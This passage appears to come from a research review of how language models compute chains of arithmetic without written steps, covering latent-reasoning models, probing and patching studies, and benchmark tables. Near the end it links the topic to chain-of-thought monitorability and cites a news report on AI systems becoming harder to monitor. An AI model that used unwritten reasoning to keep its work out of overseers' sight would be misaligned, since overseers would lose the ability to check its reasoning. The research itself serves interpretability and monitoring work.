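Liang and Pan generalise this with the greatest common divisor of the multiplier and the modulus. If the divisor is d, d states lead to each result, so a step is reversible only when d is 1. Modulo 50, 29 of the 49 multipliers lose information. They argue that the last such step usually comes near the end of a long chain, so a model can succeed with the last few updates and a rough summary of the early inputs. When the modulus was prime, no step lost information, and the last state could no longer be read from the latent steps.

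Counting these steps is too crude, though. Modulo 46, 23 of the 45 multipliers lose information, a larger share than modulo 45, yet CODI did far worse. Nearly all of those 23 are even numbers, which erase only whether the state was odd or even. Only 23 itself erases the rest. An earlier state stops mattering completely when the product of the later inputs is a multiple of the modulus. The average number of later inputs this takes, if they are random, predicts the ranking of the moduli much better:

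| Modulus | Later inputs needed to erase a state | CODI (%) | Direct answer (%) | Written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 | 100 |
| 45 | 7.8 | 67.1 | 39.9 | 100 |
| 42 | 9.1 | 66.4 | 35.7 | 100 |
| 50 | 10.4 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 100 |
| 44 | 14.8 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 97.3 |
| 49 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 100 |
| 46 | 45.1 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 93.6 |
| 41 | Never | 8.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 43 | Never | 8.6 | 5.3 | 28.7 |
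| 47 | Never | 8.3 | 2.1 | 90.9 |

The last three columns give accuracy over all lengths up to 32 inputs. The order of the moduli by accuracy is the same for CODI and the model that answers directly, so the effect is not specific to latent steps. The drop in accuracy to 28.7 per cent for written steps modulo 43 suggests that training runs vary a good deal, so small differences in the table may mean little.

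Forgetting does not fully explain the failure with prime moduli. If the test weights all lengths equally, a model that solved only the two shortest lengths and guessed the rest would score 8.2 to 8.5 per cent, almost exactly CODI's scores. Problems of those two lengths need at most one multiplication, so CODI seems to fail at the second multiplication, long before it would have to store a long history. A step-by-step solver modulo 41 also needs to store only one number at a time.

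### Composing functions

To test the theory without multiplication, Liang and Pan used 50 states and a fixed set of eight functions, each mapping every state to a next state. Some functions were reversible, and the others mapped several states to the same one. They varied the proportion of reversible functions.

On chains of two to four functions, the intermediate states were readable in order, even when every function was reversible. With five functions, all the intermediate states were readable when every function lost information, only the late ones when only some did, and none when all were reversible. With seven or nine functions, only the last intermediate state was readable if some functions lost information, and none were if all were reversible.

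This supports the claim that information loss affects which states appear on long chains. It also shows that reversible steps alone do not make CODI fail, since CODI handled four reversible functions but not two multiplications modulo 41. Multiplication may be harder to learn because its table modulo 41 has 1,640 entries, compared with 400 for eight functions on 50 states. Liang and Pan conclude that the change depends on how hard the task is for the model and its training, not on a fixed number of hops.

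### Readable steps in word problems

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether Coconut and CODI need their latent steps. Stopping the models before the first latent step almost never changed their answers on two sets of logic puzzles, but on GSM8k problems the models needed at least some of their latent steps.

Latent steps had only a small benefit on GSM8k when the training was the same. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, with latent steps, or with written steps. Using latent steps instead of answering directly changed accuracy by between -2.4 and +5.9 percentage points. Much of the apparent advantage of latent reasoning may therefore come from training on worked solutions.

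They then looked for those solutions in the latent steps. In one problem, the task is to find how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut, the logit lens showed 30, 40 and 70 in that order. Across four models, the researchers found a complete correct solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems and in 24 to 36 per cent of incorrectly answered ones. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared at most 8 per cent of the time. The search counted numbers in the question as available operands. When these were excluded, the success rate for three of the models fell to between 8 and 17 per cent.

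Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed a number in the question and checked whether the readable result changed as expected. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could verify a whole solution in 67 per cent of correctly answered problems when every step had to pass all three checks. This shows that the readable number follows the calculation, but changing the question also changes everything else in the network. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they have not shown that the model uses these steps. They cite patching experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, who found that one CODI model did need its readable intermediate results.

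Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, added a control that replaces the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned tokens. It has the same number of positions and the same staged training as Coconut, but no latent step feeds the next. These are their results for GPT-2 on GSM8k:

| Model | Positions with a readable intermediate result | Accuracy | Accuracy without those positions |
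|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | About 25% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Fixed tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The control had the most readable results and the lowest accuracy, so readable results are not evidence that feeding vectors back produced them. The results may still matter in CODI and Coconut, which lost much of their accuracy when the researchers removed the latent steps. The version with mixed stages became more accurate without them, perhaps because its training kept returning to written solutions and it wrote out the steps when it had no latent ones.

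Aswal and colleagues also ran the models on a different question and patched in the latent steps from the original one. Patching all the steps at once recovered much of the original output in CODI and Coconut, while patching single steps had small effects. So the latent steps influence the answer, but this test does not show which numbers are responsible.

The researchers also argue that the latent steps are not an ordered calculation, because the second latent step rarely matched the second written step, the third rarely matched the third, and so on. This evidence is weak for CODI, where intermediate results appeared at every other position, so even a perfectly ordered calculation would fail this test.

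Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, where they call the early latent vectors "critical causal hubs". Yet removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Nudging a vector towards the correct answer could change more than 20 per cent, which shows that the vectors can affect the output, but not that the model normally uses them to calculate.

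An interchange intervention on the latent steps would be a stronger test. Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) ran such swaps in *SCIT*. In GPT-2 models trained with CODI, the effect of the changed arithmetic travelled mainly through the values that attention copies from the latent positions, and much less through the hidden vectors. In capable models with 8 billion parameters, it travelled through the stored prompt or through the prompt and latent steps together.

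## Whether large language models use the same shortcuts

Most of the networks described so far learned only arithmetic or a similar puzzle, while large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. The evidence on how large language models compute chains of operations comes mainly from their answers. Studies of their internal circuits mostly cover one or two operations on plain numbers.

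### Three-step problems in 2024

Lin and colleagues gave three-step chain tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They told the models to answer directly and excluded replies that contained written steps. Every intermediate result lay between 0 and 22, so the models did not need modular arithmetic. They used 100 problems for each number of variable subtrahends and presented each problem in forward, reverse and shuffled order.

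GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent on problems with no variable subtrahends to about 30 per cent on problems with two, regardless of premise order. The other models also did badly on problems with two variable subtrahends, and premise order affected their accuracy much less than the number of variable subtrahends did. Problem length does not explain GPT-4o's drop, because it did better on nine-step problems with no variable subtrahends than on three-step problems with two.

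Lin and colleagues conclude that large models probably rely on shortcuts too. Their evidence is purely behavioural, and number chaining fits only part of it. On a=2+3, b=9-a, c=7-b, the right answer is 3 but number chaining gives 21. Number chaining would almost never be right on problems like this, so it cannot account for the 30 per cent that GPT-4o solved. It might account for the 70 per cent that GPT-4o got wrong, which could be tested by checking whether the wrong answers match those number chaining gives.

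Models can also stumble over subtraction when there are no variables at all. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of Meta's Llama for the results of expressions with three plain numbers from 0 to 100:

| Expression | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| A+B-C | 93.2 | 95.6 |
| A-B+C | 29.6 | 97.7 |
| A-B-C | 74.8 | 95.6 |

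The printed signs are correct in all four expressions, so number chaining would always succeed. Llama-3-8B still got A-B+C wrong about 70 per cent of the time. A fall in accuracy when subtractions appear is therefore weak evidence of number chaining. The later version had little trouble with the same expression, so results from 2024 models may not hold for later ones.

### Newer models without written steps

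Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on expressions with five to seven nested operations and on four-digit multiplication. They switched off the models' reasoning modes and showed them ten solved examples without any working. Each test had 1,000 problems. These are some of the results:

| Model | Nested operations (%) | Multiplication (%) |
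|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 69.6 |

For most models, the researchers wrote the start of the reply so that the model had to continue with the answer. This was not possible for the models marked with an asterisk, and selection effects may have influenced their scores. The researchers could not control how each provider ran its model, and they advise against reading the table as a ranking.

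Nested expressions raise the same difficulty as variable subtrahends. In 20-(9-4), the minus sign before the bracket reverses the sign of the 4, so the answer is 15, whereas ignoring the brackets would give 7. GPT-5.5 was right too often to have been ignoring the brackets, but its score is consistent with either working from the innermost bracket outwards or merging the operations.

The number of layers predicts these scores poorly. Qwen3-235B solved only 11 per cent of the nested expressions, although its 94 layers are far more than it would need for seven operations at one per layer. Qwen3.5-397B was almost perfect at multiplication but failed on most nested expressions. One possible reason is that a network can compute the partial products of a multiplication in parallel, whereas a nested operation needs the result of the one inside it. Multiplication may also be more common in training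 data.

Baherwani and colleagues then placed the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer as filler, using the same text for every problem. Filler gives a model more positions to work with but, unlike written steps, does not let it carry out more steps in a row. On nested expressions, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent in Opus 4.6. Some of filler's benefit may not come from calculation, since in one multiplication test on Qwen3-235B it still helped when the filler positions could not attend to the question.

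*AI-rithmetic* (2026) classifies the errors that models make when they add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Misaligned digits and one kind of carrying error accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. The prompt asked for only the answer, but a model can still reason before it replies, so some of these errors may come from written-out steps rather than unwritten arithmetic.

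### Many narrow rules for one addition

Nikankin and colleagues examined the internals of pretrained models and described their arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises and extends that work. A small share of the MLP neurons, mostly in the middle and later layers, responds to simple patterns. One neuron may be active when the result lies in a certain range, another when it leaves a certain remainder, and another when the two operands are equal. Removing these neurons ruins the model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities largely intact.

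Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly splits addition between parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the answer and another works out the last digit. For 36+59, the last digits 6 and 9 give a 5. If the rough path places the answer between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The word "heuristic" is slightly misleading, because the neurons' patterns can together single out the right answer even though each pattern fits many answers. Several circles do the same in the small modular adders. Unlike number chaining, a large enough collection of patterns could be exact over a whole range of numbers. Language models also seem to use part of the modular adders' method, since Mamidanna and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zhou and colleagues that language models use waves to add.

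This evidence doesn't show how a model handles a chain, because the model could apply the narrow rules at each step of a sequential circuit or once to the merged total of a signed sum.

### Three numbers at the last token

Mamidanna and colleagues tried to find the least computation that Llama-3-8B needs for A+B+C. They restricted the model's 32 layers in three stages:

| Layers | What the model can still do |
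|---|---|
| First 15 | Process each token without information about the other numbers |
| Next 2 | Pass information from every token to the last one |
| Final 15 | Calculate at the last token only |

They imposed the first stage by replacing each token's state with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the full model got right. When they extended the first stage by one more layer, performance collapsed.

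In the restricted model, the position of B never receives A, so it cannot compute A+B and pass on the result. Mamidanna and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not build up the answer across positions. The small GPT-2 trained on ordered equations did, moving each result from the end of one equation to the end of the next. The restricted model could still add in sequence at the last token, where 15 layers operate on that token alone. That is enough to add A and B first and then C. Yao and colleagues' networks worked through a chain of facts at one position in this way. The full model might also compute A+B at an earlier position without needing it for the answer.

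The result for A+B+C does not extend to every expression. With the same restrictions, Llama-3-8B kept only 31.2 per cent of its correct answers on A-B+C, the expression it usually got wrong even without them. Llama-3.1-8B kept at least 96.7 per cent on all four three-number expressions, but only 50.3 per cent when multiplying two numbers.

### The same sum as symbols, words and code

According to Naganna and colleagues, the restricted model from *All for One* fails on word problems and code. To test whether the same neurons still produce the answer in each format, they gave three Llama models the same calculations as plain arithmetic, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 96.9 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75.4 per cent in plain arithmetic and 65.3 per cent in word problems.

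Within each model, a linear probe at the last token first predicted the answer with more than 50 per cent accuracy at the same layer in all three formats. The researchers then ranked neurons by how much patching them changed the answer, and the top-ranked neurons overlapped strongly between formats. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, keeping about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and replacing the other late MLP neurons with their averages preserved nearly all of the signal for the right answer. Removing the shared neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of random ones.

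For problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, the researchers also copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures arise mostly from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

However, the copying test cannot locate the cause of a failure. It copies late activations at the last token from a run with the same numbers, and those activations may already contain the answer. If the model had misread a number in the word problem several layers earlier, copying them would still have corrected the output. The evidence that each neuron has the same function in every format is also mixed. The neurons' sets of patterns overlapped well above chance, but only 53.9 per cent of the shared neurons for addition,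 and 23.5 per cent of those for subtraction, had exactly the same classification in all three formats.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports a related result for three-number expressions in five models. The circuits were similar for numerals and number words, but different when the model had to spell out an expression instead of calculating it. So a model seems to use the same arithmetic components for several formats, while the paths that carry the numbers to them may vary. One circuit diagram is unlikely to cover every prompt, as with variable binding, where pretrained models mix several ways of finding a value.

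### When the models can write their steps

The probes that Kudo and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5-7B show how little of a chain this model works out in advance when it expects to write the steps. For A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2, these are the highest accuracies before the writing began:

| Value | Operations needed | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6 |
| B | 2 | 22.6 |
| A | 3 | 18.1 |

Listing the equations in the order needed to solve them hardly helped. When a two-step problem gave A=2+3 before B=1+A, the probe still recovered B only 21.6 per cent of the time. The patching results were consistent with the probe results. Changing the activations over the written steps could change the final answer, but changing those over the original problem could not.

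These models were given three examples with written steps, so they had little need to finish the calculation early. The results therefore do not show what they would do if they had to answer immediately.

### What carries over from small models

Pretraining is one reason the small-model results may not apply directly to large language models. Lin and colleagues' 24-layer GPT-2 learned shuffled chains far better from pretrained weights than from random ones. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, finds that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also help. A small network's failure when trained from scratch is therefore a poor predictor of whether a large pretrained model will fail.

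Tokenisation can change the problem a model has to solve. The Llama-3 models in these circuit studies represent every whole number up to 999 as one token, so they can produce a three-digit answer in one step. A model that writes digits separately faces the same carry problem as the small adders. Training data matter too, because large models are trained on equations in many orders and formats, and companies rarely disclose whether the data included synthetic chains. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that training on such chains could have inflated the scores in their test.

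A deeper network has room for more methods. If each addition needs more than one layer, five steps take up much of a 12-layer network, but a 94-layer network can fit a sequential circuit, an associative scan and several partial rules side by side.

The question has become more pressing because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the UK AI Security Institute's study *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the report, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models.

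Studies of small models provide methods to test for in large models, the wrong answers each method would give, and patching experiments that can tell the methods apart. They cannot show which method GPT-6 Astra uses or how many steps it can take. Outside researchers can run the patching experiments only on models with public weights, and the best of those in Baherwani and colleagues' test solved just 34.5 per cent of the nested expressions. But Llama-3.1-8B reliably solves three-number expressions, so a researcher could test whether it adds A and B before adding C by running the fixed-result test at the last token, changing A and B but keeping A+B the same.
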